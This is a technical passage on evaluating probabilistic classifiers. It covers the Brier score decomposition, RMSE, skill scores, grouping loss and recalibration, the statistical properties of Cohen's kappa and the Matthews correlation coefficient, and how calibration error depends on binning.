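A is perfectly calibrated and D's forecasts are off by 0.30, but D has the lower RMSE (0.424 against 0.500) because its resolution of 0.16 is larger than its calibration term of 0.09. A lower RMSE on the same cases therefore does not imply better calibration.

D's lower error reflects a real advantage for people who act whenever the forecast is above a threshold. If the threshold is below 0.4 or above 0.6, they take the same actions with A and D. If it is between 0.4 and 0.6, people using D act only in the high-risk group, which has a lower expected loss than acting in all cases or in none.

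Good calibration also does not imply useful forecasts, as A shows, or even require knowledge of the subject. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recall a theorem that Foster proved with Rakesh Vohra in 1998: a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. They conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

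Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that if two forecasters have equal Brier scores on the same cases, neither can be better on both calibration and resolution. Any advantage on one comes with an equal disadvantage on the other.

### Why scores from different datasets cannot be ranked

The outcome variance cancels out when two forecasters face the same cases. It does not cancel when the cases differ, and it depends heavily on the base rate. Someone who always forecasts the base rate, and so has no information about individual cases, gets these scores:

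| Base rate | Brier score | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.10 |

A forecaster who always says 1% for an event that happens 1% of the time has an RMSE of about 0.10. Forecaster C, who knows the true probability in every case, has an RMSE of 0.30. A low RMSE is easier to get on the rare event because nearly every outcome is 0 and nearly every forecast is close to 0.

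Yates describes two diagnosticians with Brier scores of 0.13 and 0.23, each for a different pool of patients. In the first pool, 10% of patients had the disease, so forecasting 10% for everyone would have scored 0.09. In the second, 45% had it, so forecasting 45% for everyone would have scored 0.2475. The first diagnostician did 0.04 worse than forecasting the base rate, while the second did 0.0175 better despite having the worse Brier score.

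Brier scores from different populations may not be comparable even when the base rates match. Hoessly simulated two populations with a base rate of 50%. In one, the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and forecasts with random errors of up to 0.2 had a median Brier score of 0.179. In the other, more of the true probabilities were near 0.5, and perfect forecasts had a median score of 0.2. The perfect forecasts scored worse because outcomes in the second population were harder to predict.

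### Skill scores and relative errors

The usual remedy is to compare each score with that of a simple reference forecast for the same cases:

- Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the reference)
- Root relative squared error = 100% × (RMSE / RMSE of the reference)

With the base rate as the reference, the skill score equals resolution minus the calibration term, divided by the outcome variance. A score of 1 means no error at all, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative score means that the reference was better. Weka prints the root relative squared error, with the base rates in the training data as the reference, and for this measure lower is better. Weka also prints a relative absolute error, which divides the MAE by the reference's MAE. If the training data also have a base rate of 50%, the four forecasters get:

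| Forecaster | Brier skill score | Root relative squared error | Relative absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 0.60 | 63% | 20% |
| C | 0.64 | 60% | 36% |
| D | 0.28 | 85% | 84% |

If the skill score and the root relative squared error use the same reference, each can be calculated from the other. C's root relative squared error is 60%, so its skill score is 1 − 0.60² = 0.64. The two measures can still give different impressions, because C's error is 40% below the reference by the root relative squared error and 64% below it by the skill score. The relative absolute error still ranks B ahead of C, because dividing by a constant does not remove the reward for overstatement.

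These ratios correct for the base rate. The forecaster who always says 1% gets a skill score of 0, and Yates's two diagnosticians get −0.44 and 0.07. The root relative squared error also corrects for the number of classes, because Weka divides the squared errors by that number in both the numerator and the denominator, where it cancels. In Weka's golf example, the decision tree's cross-validated RMSE of 0.4818 is hard to judge without a baseline. Forecasting a 9/14 chance of play every day would have given 0.479, so the tree's probabilities were no better than the overall frequency.

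The ratios still combine calibration and resolution, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster with a resolution of 0.07 would have the same skill score as D. They also depend on how predictable the cases are. Hoessly simulated outcomes from a model of osteoporosis, which 7% of the people in the underlying survey had. Forecasts equal to the model's true probabilities had a median Brier score of 0.054, compared with about 0.065 for always forecasting 7%. That is a skill score of only 0.17, and no forecaster with the same information could expect to do better.

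The reference itself can also be too easy to beat. Suppose that all the high-risk cases in the example came from one hospital and all the low-risk cases from another. C's forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 would then be nothing more than each hospital's base rate. C would have a skill score of 0.64 on the pooled cases and 0 within either hospital. Siegert gives a similar warning about outcomes that follow a trend. In his example, forecasts of Europe's average summer temperature had an error more than a third below that of a reference built from the whole record, but less than a quarter below that of one built from the previous summer's temperature. (The measure was a relative of the Brier score for quantities.)

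### Different risks behind the same forecast

A calibrated forecast is right on average for the cases that receive it, but it can be wrong for every one of them. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a classifier that assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. If everyone in one half of the group has cancer and 20% of the other half do, no one in the group has a risk of 60%.

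The cost of such mixing is the grouping loss, the average squared difference between a case's true probability and the average true probability of all cases with the same forecast. With it, the expected Brier score has three parts, none of which can be negative:

Expected Brier score = calibration term + grouping loss + average of q(1 − q)

Here q is the true probability, and the last part is the uncertainty that remains even when q is known. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) works through a case identical to forecaster A's, with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a constant forecast of 0.5. The calibration term is 0, the grouping loss is 0.16 and the remaining uncertainty is 0.09. For forecaster D, the three parts are 0.09, 0 and 0.09.

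The calibration term and the grouping loss add up to the average squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities. A's forecasts differ from the true probability by 0.4 in every case, and D's by 0.3. D is therefore closer to the truth about each individual and has a lower RMSE, even though D is badly calibrated and A is perfectly calibrated.

Masnadi-Shirazi (2013), in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers*, argues that two forecasters with the same evidence should not differ in refinement, and that only new kinds of data can improve it. The argument assumes that different evidence always leads to a different forecast. This assumption fails for A, which gives 0.5 to both groups, and may fail for any classifier that condenses many features into one number. New data can reduce the remaining uncertainty. If a test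 could identify the five high-risk cases in which the event will not happen, their probability given everything known would no longer be 0.9.

Nobody can calculate the grouping loss exactly outside simulations, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound for it. They take cases with similar forecasts, divide them into regions with a decision tree fitted to part of the data, and compare the regions' event frequencies in the rest of the data. If cases with a forecast of 0.7 divide into equal halves with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss among them is at least 0.01. The method also corrects for chance differences between small regions and for the variation that binning adds.

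They applied it to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but most of the classifiers had a substantial amount on 30,000 unusual renditions, such as paintings, toys and origami. One classifier, after a correction that made it well calibrated overall, was still strongly overconfident on some of the pictures and underconfident on others. A language model that matched questions to topics also had grouping loss on topics absent from its training, but showed no sign of it on familiar ones. The method gives only a minimum, so there may be some grouping loss even where they found none.

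The harm from grouping loss depends on the decision. In the cancer example, a doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 10% would still treat both subgroups if their true risks were known. A doctor with a threshold of 50% would treat people whose risk is 20%, because their forecast is 60%. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves that grouping loss is most likely to cause worse decisions when the calibrated forecast is close to the threshold.

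### Removing the calibration term

Recalibration replaces each of a classifier's forecasts with how often the event happened when the classifier gave that forecast. If it rained on 40% of the days with a forecast of 70%, Foster and Hart would change each of those forecasts to 40%. If the frequencies are right, the calibration term becomes zero and refinement does not change, so the Brier score falls by exactly the original calibration term. D's forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.9 and 0.1, as do B's forecasts of 1 and 0, so both now give the same forecasts as C. A's forecasts do not change. Cases that shared a forecast before recalibration still share one afterward, so recalibration cannot distinguish between them and does not reduce the grouping loss.

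Someone who judged the correction of B's forecasts by MAE would reject it, because C has the higher MAE.

Foster and Hart's correction requires hindsight, because the forecaster learns the frequency only after the outcomes. But they prove that forecasters can get the same improvement in the long run by using the frequency on earlier days with the same forecast. Machine-learning practitioners usually fit a curve, called a calibration map, to cases kept apart from the training data and apply it to new forecasts. The shape of the curve matters, as Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) explain in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*. The popular logistic curve can pull forecasts away from 0.5, which would help D, but it suits overconfident forecasts poorly and can worsen forecasts that are already calibrated.

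Some methods also throw information away. Histogram binning gives the same new value to all forecasts in a bin, even if the original classifier distinguished between them. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a study from 2022 in which Gupta and Ramdas had judged recalibration methods by calibration error alone and found a form of histogram binning the best. Resin used the forecasts of the same seven image classifiers and split their Brier scores, averaged over the classes. These are the averages for a set of pictures with ten classes:

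| Forecasts | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0006 | 0.0828 | 0.0078 | 4.9% |
| After histogram binning | 0.0001 | 0.0718 | 0.0183 | 11.0% |
| After smoothed isotonic regression | 0.0005 | 0.0828 | 0.0076 | 5.0% |

Histogram binning removed most of the calibration term, but it reduced resolution by about 20 times as much, and the Brier score more than doubled. On a set with 100 classes, the classification error rate rose from 22.5% to 51.7%. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls as the original forecast rises. Resin's version smooths the steps in that curve so that different forecasts stay different, and it slightly improved the Brier score on both sets.

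### The case for a single score

The Brier score gives a way to weigh calibration against resolution when choosing one forecaster. On the same cases, an extra 0.01 of resolution offsets an extra 0.01 in the calibration term. This equal weighting is justified because half the Brier score is the average loss from decisions over all thresholds, and the two changes alter that average by equal and opposite amounts. Gupta and Ramdas's result shows that judging by one part alone can hide a problem that the Brier score would reveal at once.

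Other proper scores weigh calibration against resolution differently. Bröcker showed in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that the split into calibration, resolution and outcome uncertainty extends to strictly proper scores in general. Under log loss, D's calibration term is 0.226, which is still smaller than its 0.368 advantage over A from sorting the cases. B's calibration term is infinite, so no amount of resolution can offset it.

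Weighting the two parts equally makes sense if people will use the forecasts unchanged. A developer who can still recalibrate them should give more weight to resolution, since D can become C but A cannot. In *Mean Bias, Mean Absolute Error, and Brier Score*, a teaching supplement on medical tests, Kohn (2020) doubts that comparing Brier scores or their roots is very informative. Kohn recommends calibration plots, ROC curves and net benefit, which measures how useful the forecasts are at a chosen threshold. Yates, however, thought in 1982 that research emphasized calibration and perhaps neglected more important qualities.

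### Why report the square root

Despite these doubts, Kohn prefers the RMSE to the Brier score when one of them has to be reported. Brier scores are on a squared scale and are often very small, whereas the RMSE is on the same scale as the probabilities. The RMSE is also the hypotenuse of a right triangle whose other two sides are the square roots of the calibration term and of refinement. For D, both of those sides are 0.30, so the RMSE is 0.424. For B, they are 0.10 and 0.30, so the RMSE is 0.316.

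Kohn illustrates this with three fictitious laboratories that predict whether a cancer will return within five years:

| Laboratory | Root of calibration term | Root of refinement | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleakhaus | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| PolyANA | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| AgnoSIA | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

AgnoSIA gives every patient the same risk, so its forecasts cannot help anyone decide who needs chemotherapy. Bleakhaus separates patients by risk as well as PolyANA does, but overstates the risks so much that its RMSE is the highest of the three.

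RMSE is the square root of the Brier score, so it ranks classifiers in the same order, but the percentage differences between them are smaller. D's Brier score is 28% below A's, but its RMSE is only 15% below. PolyANA and AgnoSIA have Brier scores of 0.158 and 0.162, but both their RMSEs round to 0.40.

Because its scale is familiar, RMSE is also easy to misread. C's RMSE of 0.30 does not mean that C's probabilities are wrong by 0.30. D's forecasts are wrong by 0.30, and its RMSE is 0.424.

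## Mathematical results on kappa

Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to measure how far two people agree when they sort the same cases into categories, such as two doctors diagnosing the same patients. Unlike the Brier score, it was designed for a setting with no probabilities and no known right answers. Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, say it is meant to measure "chance-corrected" agreement. The correction is needed because two doctors who each call 90% of patients healthy would agree on 82% of them even if each chose which ones at random.

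To score a classifier with kappa, software treats the actual classes as one rater's labels and the predicted classes as the other's. Researchers who make maps from satellite images adopted this method in the early 1980s, according to Foody's *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient in the assessment and comparison*. Machine-learning libraries such as scikit-learn and caret later included kappa.

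### Labels and thresholds

Forecasters B, C and D have the same kappa, 0.8, although their probabilities differ. One set of probabilities can also have very different kappas.

Suppose a fifth forecaster gives 0.45 to the high-risk group and 0.05 to the low-risk group. At a threshold of 0.5, every case gets the label "no event", so kappa is 0, as it is for forecaster A. At a threshold of 0.25, the labels match those of B, C and D, and kappa is 0.8. The Brier score is 0.1925 at both thresholds.

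This forecaster's probabilities are half what they should be, but even the true probabilities can have a kappa of 0. Take 1,000 cases, of which 100 have a true probability of 0.4 and 900 have one of 0.02. The expected number of events is 40 in the first group and 18 in the second. A forecaster who gives the true probabilities gets these results:

| Threshold | Correct labels | Events found | Kappa |
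|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.2% | 0 of 58 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 92.2% | 40 of 58 | 0.47 |

The forecasts would seem worthless to someone who saw only the kappa at the usual threshold of 0.5, although no forecaster with the same information could do better. Lowering the threshold raises kappa but makes more labels wrong.

### Rare events

Kappa also depends on the base rate, which researchers on rater agreement call prevalence. Consider two classifiers, each with 90 correct labels in 100 cases:

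| | Events labelled "event" | Events missed | False alarms | Non-events labelled "no event" | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.80 |
| Second classifier | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 0.44 |

The difference is easier to see if the formula is written in terms of errors:

κ = 1 − (observed errors / errors expected by chance)

Both classifiers make ten errors. In the first table, half the cases are events and half the labels are "event", so chance would produce 50 errors, and kappa is 1 − 10/50. In the second, both shares are 10%, so chance would produce 18 errors, and kappa is 1 − 10/18.

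The second classifier misses half of the events, and half of its alarms are false, so its low kappa is reasonable, although critics call it a paradox because agreement is high. Labelling all 100 cases "no event" would match the classifier's accuracy of 90%, but would give a kappa of 0 rather than 0.44.

The base rate still affects kappa when the classifier is equally good at recognizing each class. Foody considers a classifier that labels 90% of the events and 90% of the non-events correctly, and applies it to populations with different base rates. The formula gives:

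| Base rate | Accuracy | Share of alarms that are right | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 0.59 |
| 5% | 90% | 32% | 0.43 |
| 1% | 90% | 8% | 0.14 |

Kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.14 because false alarms from the large class outnumber the events. This matters to a person who has to act on the alarms, but the classifier itself has not become worse. Kappas from places or years with different base rates are therefore hard to compare.

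This is the basis of the usual defence of kappa, that it is informative if the reader also knows the class frequencies. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, cite several researchers who take this view, including some who think kappa is imperfect but better than the raw share of agreements. The defence works best when people compare classifiers on the same cases, because the base rate is then the same for all.

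Foody replies that a reader who needs the class frequencies anyway would do better with the whole table of right and wrong labels and the accuracy for each class. Anyone who wants kappa can calculate it from that table. Foody also objects to correcting for chance, because a label on a map is either right or wrong, and a user of the map does not care whether a label was correct by chance.

Chance agreement can also be defined in other ways. Scott's pi, an earlier measure, assumes that both raters have the same category frequencies and estimates them by pooling the raters' labels. Foody suggests that a fixed value of one divided by the number of classes may suit classifiers better. With two classes this gives 2 × accuracy − 1, or 0.80 for both classifiers in the first comparison above. This removes the effect of the base rate but gives no information beyond accuracy, and a person who always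 says "no event" would also score 0.80 if the event occurred 10% of the time.

### Unequal numbers of misses and false alarms

Kappa depends on how the errors are divided between misses and false alarms, as well as on their number. Let a be the number of events labelled correctly, b the misses, c the false alarms and d the non-events labelled correctly, with n cases in all. Chance agreement is then:

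Pₑ = [(a + b)(a + c) + (b + d)(c + d)] / n²

The expanded formula for chance agreement contains the term 2bc, and b and c otherwise appear in it only as their sum. If a, d and the total number of errors, b + c, stay fixed, chance agreement is therefore highest when b equals c. Accuracy does not depend on how the errors are divided between b and c, so kappa is lowest when they are divided evenly.

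If a and d are both 30, for instance, 60 of 100 labels are right. Kappa is then 0.20 with 20 misses and 20 false alarms, but 0.31 with 40 misses and no false alarms. Two raters who use the categories in the same proportions can therefore have a lower kappa than two who use them in different proportions, even if both pairs agree on the same number of cases. Warrens (2010), in *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa*, proves this for any number of categories. *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa*, a later paper by Warrens, explains that this happens because raters with similar habits would agree more often by chance.

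The result does not carry over directly to classifiers tested on the same cases. There the number of events is fixed, so turning a miss into a false alarm also changes a and d. Suppose that 20 of 100 cases are events and that three classifiers each make ten errors:

| Misses | False alarms | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.62 |

Here an even split between misses and false alarms gives a kappa in the middle. When events are rare, each extra "event" label lowers chance agreement, so for a given number of errors, kappa is higher for the classifier with more false alarms. If 80 of the cases were events, the order would be reversed. Ranking classifiers by kappa therefore favors either misses or false alarms depending on the base rate, regardless of how harmful each kind of error is.

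Powers (2012), in *The Problem with Kappa*, holds fixed the share of cases a classifier gets right without guessing, rather than its accuracy, and finds that kappa falls when the proportions of its predicted labels differ from the class frequencies. In one example, 80% of cases are positive, and the classifier is certain to be right in 15% of cases and guesses in the rest. If 80% of its guesses are positive, its accuracy is 72.8% and its kappa is 0.15. If only 20% of its guesses are positive, its accuracy drops to 42.2% and its kappa to 0.08.

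Powers prefers informedness, which is the share of events labelled correctly plus the share of non-events labelled correctly, minus 1. It is 0.15 for both versions of this classifier, and 0.80 at all four base rates in Foody's example. Informedness would suit someone who wants to know how well a classifier separates two classes whatever their frequencies, but it would not show that only 8% of the alarms are right when the base rate is 1%.

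Foody works out how far kappa can vary at a fixed accuracy. With 95% of 1,000 labels correct, kappa can range from −0.026 to 0.900. The lowest value comes from a classifier that misses all 25 events, raises 25 false alarms and correctly labels the other 950 cases "no event". The highest comes from 475 correct labels in each class and 50 false alarms. Nearly all of this range is due to class frequencies. Dividing the 50 errors in the second case evenly between misses and false alarms would lower kappa by only 0.0002.

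Many researchers interpret kappa with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, which runs from "poor" to "almost perfect". Landis and Koch described its divisions as arbitrary. A classifier with 95% accuracy could fall anywhere on the scale. In Foody's example, a classifier correctly labels 40 of 42 events and 911 of 958 non-events, about 95% of each class. Its kappa is about 0.60, or "moderate". Foody considers this classification very accurate and the scale misleading. But 47 of the 87 alarms are false, so "moderate" may be a fair description for someone who has to check each one.

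### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Many of kappa's critics recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient, which the biochemist Brian Matthews used in 1975 to assess predictions of protein structure. With two classes, it is the ordinary correlation between the actual and the predicted labels, both coded 0 or 1. It is 1 if every label is right, 0 if the labels are unrelated to the classes, and −1 if every label is wrong:

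MCC = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(b + d)(a + c)(c + d)]

Delgado and Tibau show how closely it is related to kappa. Define two quantities:

- α = (ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d)]
- β = (ad − bc) / [(a + c)(c + d)]

Kappa is the harmonic mean of α and β, 2αβ/(α + β). The Matthews coefficient is their geometric mean, √(αβ), with a minus sign if ad is less than bc. The harmonic mean of two positive numbers is never above their geometric mean, so kappa is never further from 0 than the Matthews coefficient. Kappa and the Matthews coefficient are equal if α equals β, which happens when there are as many misses as false alarms. Delgado and Tibau prove that they are also equal for more than two classes if the table is symmetric, meaning that the classifier mistakes class i for class j as often as j for i.

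For labels that are better than chance, the Matthews coefficient exceeds kappa by at most about 0.13. This gap is largest when all the errors are of one kind and the Matthews coefficient is about 0.3. In the example with 40 misses and no false alarms, α is 0.18 and β is 1, which gives a kappa of 0.31 and a Matthews coefficient of 0.43. Splitting the errors evenly between misses and false alarms gives 0.20 on both measures, so unequal errors raise the Matthews coefficient more than kappa.

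Like kappa, the Matthews coefficient depends on the base rate. For a classifier that labels 90% of each class correctly, it falls from 0.80 at a base rate of 50% to 0.62, 0.50 and 0.26 at base rates of 10%, 5% and 1%. This fall is smaller than kappa's but still large enough to mislead someone comparing two populations.

The two measures can also disagree about which of two classifiers is better on the same cases. Suppose again that 20 of 100 cases are events:

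| Classifier | Misses | False alarms | Kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about alarms | 10 | 0 | 0.615 | 0.667 |
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Kappa is slightly higher for the balanced classifier, and the Matthews coefficient is higher for the cautious one. Which classifier is better depends on the losses from misses and false alarms. If each miss has a loss of 1 − c and each false alarm a loss of c, the total loss is 6 for the balanced classifier and 10(1 − c) for the cautious one. The balanced classifier is therefore better when c is below 0.4, and the cautious one when c is above 0.4.

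### When more errors raise kappa

Delgado and Tibau make the stronger claim that a worse classifier can get a higher kappa. One of their examples has three classes, with only one correct label in each. The classifier mistakes class 1 for class 2 in A cases and class 2 for class 3 in A² cases, where A is allowed to grow. It makes each of the other four kinds of error once.

| A | Correct labels | MCC | Kappa |
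|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 of 117 | −0.388 | −0.100 |
| 25 | 3 of 657 | −0.448 | −0.041 |
| 50 | 3 of 2,557 | −0.472 | −0.020 |
| 100 | 3 of 10,107 | −0.486 | −0.010 |

As the number of errors grows, the Matthews coefficient falls and kappa rises towards 0, the value for random labels. With A at 100, nearly all the cases belong to class 2 and nearly all the labels are class 3. Random labels with those frequencies would be right only about 1% of the time, so a classifier that is almost never right does only slightly worse than chance. Delgado and Tibau conclude that researchers should stop using kappa to compare classifiers.

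The example is correct, but it is unlike the situation of someone choosing a classifier. All the kappas are negative, so random labels would do better than any of these classifiers. The class sizes also change from row to row, with class 2 going from 102 cases in the first row to 10,002 in the last, so the classifiers are not labelling the same cases. Delgado and Tibau's other examples of the reversal share both features.

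Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, distinguish two requirements. The score should rise when an error is corrected, and it should also rise when correct cases are added or wrong ones removed. With two classes, kappa meets only the first requirement, while the Matthews coefficient meets both. With more than two classes, both measures can fail even the first.

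How much this matters in practice depends on whether kappa can fail when it is positive. With two classes it cannot. The derivative of kappa with respect to the number of misses has the same sign as

−c[(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)] − (ad − bc)(a + 2b + d)

If kappa is positive, ad is greater than bc, so the expression is negative. Extra misses therefore lower a positive kappa, and by symmetry extra false alarms do too.

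A similar calculation applies to more classes when the set of cases is fixed. Suppose class i has nᵢ cases and class j has nⱼ. Correcting the label of a class i case from j to i lowers kappa only if nᵢ − nⱼ is greater than n/(1 − κ). This difference cannot exceed n, so kappa can fall only if it is already negative. For classifiers compared on the same test cases, all with kappas above 0, kappa therefore rises when one corrects an error and makes no new ones.

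### Measures of labels and measures of probabilities

Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more informative than Cohen's kappa*, recommend the Matthews coefficient over both kappa and the Brier score. Their case against kappa rests on classifiers that do worse than chance. If a classifier gets all 100 labels wrong, with 99 misses and one false alarm, the Matthews coefficient is −1 and kappa is −0.02. The Matthews coefficient is more useful here because a kappa near 0 hides the fact that reversing every label would make them all correct. For classifiers that do better than chance, Chicco and colleagues call the difference between the two measures "negligible".

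One argument against the Brier score uses a classifier that gives a probability of 1 − ε to every event and ε to every non-event, where ε is below 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5 all its labels are correct, so the Matthews coefficient is 1, but the Brier score is ε², which can be anything from 0 to just under 0.25. If the classifier swaps the two probabilities, all its labels are wrong and the Matthews coefficient is −1, but the Brier score can be just above 0.25. A classifier with a Brier score close to 0.25 can therefore have all its labels correct or all of them wrong.

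Chicco and colleagues illustrate this with ten cases, five of them events, and forecasts of only 0.499 and 0.501. One set of forecasts gives two correct labels, a Matthews coefficient of −0.6 and a Brier score of 0.251. The other gives eight correct labels, a coefficient of 0.6 and a Brier score of 0.249. They describe both Brier scores as good and conclude that the measure is ambiguous.

However, always forecasting 0.5 is uninformative and still gives a Brier score of 0.25, so neither score is good. Both sets of forecasts are almost identical to 0.5, and their scores are almost identical to 0.25. A person who read 0.501 as a probability would learn practically nothing from it. Recalibration could recover information from the forecasts, since the event happened in 80% of one group and 20% of the other. When the Brier score is split into its components, this information appears as a resolution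 of 0.09, which a calibration term of about the same size nearly cancels in both cases.

Chicco and colleagues make the same mistake with six larger examples, whose forecasts they drew at random from chosen distributions. The Matthews coefficients run from −0.84 to −0.73 and the Brier scores from 0.414 to 0.486. All six Brier scores are far worse than 0.25, so the forecasts are bad by both measures. Chicco and colleagues call these Brier scores slightly good because the scores are closer to 0 than to 1.

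Another example from Chicco and colleagues shows that the Matthews coefficient ignores how close each forecast is to 0 or 1. They take the ten forecasts with eight correct labels and move the eight correct ones to 0.001 or 0.999, leaving the two wrong ones at 0.499 and 0.501. The labels do not change, so the Matthews coefficient stays at 0.6, while the Brier score improves from 0.249 to 0.05. Chicco and colleagues acknowledge that the Brier score can help separate such cases. They then suggest that a practitioner could choose the original forecasts because their Brier score is higher, although a lower Brier score is better.

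Chicco and colleagues defend the use of labels by arguing that a clinic, for example, must distinguish clearly between healthy people and patients. A measure of labels is appropriate if the threshold is already fixed and nobody will see the probabilities. But the Matthews coefficient cannot help a doctor decide whether to believe a forecast of 20%, or whether to act on it at a threshold of 10%. The coefficient is 0.8 for forecasters B, C and D, the same as kappa, because each has five misses and five false alarms. It therefore gives no reason to choose C, who reports the true probabilities, over D, whose forecasts are off by 0.30.

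### Agreement between raters

Swapping the predicted and actual labels does not change kappa or the Matthews coefficient. For example, consider two classifiers, each tested on 100 cases. The first finds ten of 20 events and raises no false alarms. The second finds all ten of ten events but also raises ten false alarms. Both have a kappa of 0.62, although a user would regard their faults as very different. Their informedness differs, at 0.50 for the first and 0.89 for the second.

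If the two sets of labels come from two doctors instead, the tables describe the same disagreement. One doctor diagnoses a disease in ten patients, and the other diagnoses it in those ten and ten more. Nobody knows who is right, so it should not matter whose labels come first. Powers concludes that "None of the symmetric Kappas designed for raters are suitable for classifiers", and recommends the Matthews coefficient for comparing two equally valid sets of ratings. Foody would drop kappa from routine accuracy assessments but still allows it for measuring how well several interpreters of the same images agree.

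## Estimating calibration from a limited number of outcomes

In the example of 100 cases, the event happens exactly as often as the true probabilities imply, so D's gap of 0.30 between forecast and frequency has no sampling error. With real data, chance affects the frequencies, and the measured gap also depends on how analysts group cases with similar forecasts.

### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots how often the event happened against the forecasts. To build one:

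1. Sort the cases into bins by forecast. The bins can have equal widths (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) or hold equal numbers of cases.
2. In each bin, calculate the average forecast and the share of cases in which the event happened.
3. Plot one point per bin, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the frequency on the vertical axis.
4. Compare the points with the diagonal, where forecast and frequency are equal.

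D's points, at (0.4, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.9), are below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right, which is the usual pattern for forecasts that are too close to 0.5. B's points, at (0, 0.1) and (1, 0.9), show the opposite pattern.

Some older reliability diagrams put each point at the centre of its bin instead of at the average forecast. Silva Filho and colleagues show how this can mislead. Suppose four cases have a forecast of 0 and one of them is an event, while four others have a forecast of 1 and three of them are events. With two equal-width bins, the centres are 0.25 and 0.75, so both points fall on the diagonal even though each forecast differs from the observed frequency by 0.25.

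The reliability of a calibration estimate also depends on the number of cases in each bin. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. It rained on eight of the 15 occasions with a forecast of 40–49%, or 53% of the time. This is weak evidence that the forecasts were too low, because if the true probability had been 45% each time, the frequency would have had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, which is larger than the 8-point difference. The two highest bins held one forecast each.

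Bröcker and Smith proposed consistency resampling to show this uncertainty. The analyst repeatedly resamples the actual forecasts, generates outcomes as if those forecasts were the true probabilities, and marks the range in which the resulting frequencies usually fall. An observed frequency well outside this range is evidence of miscalibration.

### Three summary measures

Let bin k hold a share wₖ of the cases, with an average forecast p̄ₖ and an event frequency fₖ. Three measures summarize the gaps:

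- Calibration-in-the-large = mean forecast − base rate
- Expected calibration error (ECE) = Σ wₖ|p̄ₖ − fₖ|
- Root mean squared calibration error = √(Σ wₖ(p̄ₖ − fₖ)²)

Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with 30 cases and five bins:

| Bin | Cases | Average forecast | Frequency | Forecast minus frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.43 | −0.08 |
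| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.05 |

Calibration-in-the-large is 0.09, the ECE is 0.19 and the root mean squared calibration error is 0.25. Calibration-in-the-large is the smallest because gaps in opposite directions cancel. The root mean squared calibration error is higher than the ECE because squaring gives more weight to the large gap in the fourth bin. Some researchers also report the largest single gap, here 0.49, but that figure can depend entirely on a bin with very few cases.

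Root mean squared calibration error is easy to confuse with RMSE, which compares each forecast with an outcome of 0 or 1. D has a root mean squared calibration error of 0.30 and an RMSE of 0.424, while C has 0 and 0.30. If all the cases in each bin have the same forecast, squaring the root mean squared calibration error gives the calibration term of the Brier score.

### Too few bins and too many

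With few bins, opposite errors can cancel inside a bin. With three bins of equal width, D's forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 both fall in the middle bin. The average forecast and the observed frequency in that bin are both 0.5, so D's ECE is 0. With two or four bins, the ECE is 0.30.

With many bins, chance looks like miscalibration. In a bin of 100 cases with a true probability of 0.5, the frequency has a standard deviation of 0.05, and a perfect forecaster shows an average gap of about 0.04. Suppose a forecaster gives the true probabilities for 1,000 cases, all of them slightly different but very close to 0.5. The average ECE then depends on the number of bins:

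| Equal-count bins | Cases per bin | Average ECE of a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 25 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.50 |

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04 could come from real miscalibration or from chance alone, and a reader can't tell which without knowing how many cases are in each bin. Halving the contribution of chance requires four times as many cases per bin.

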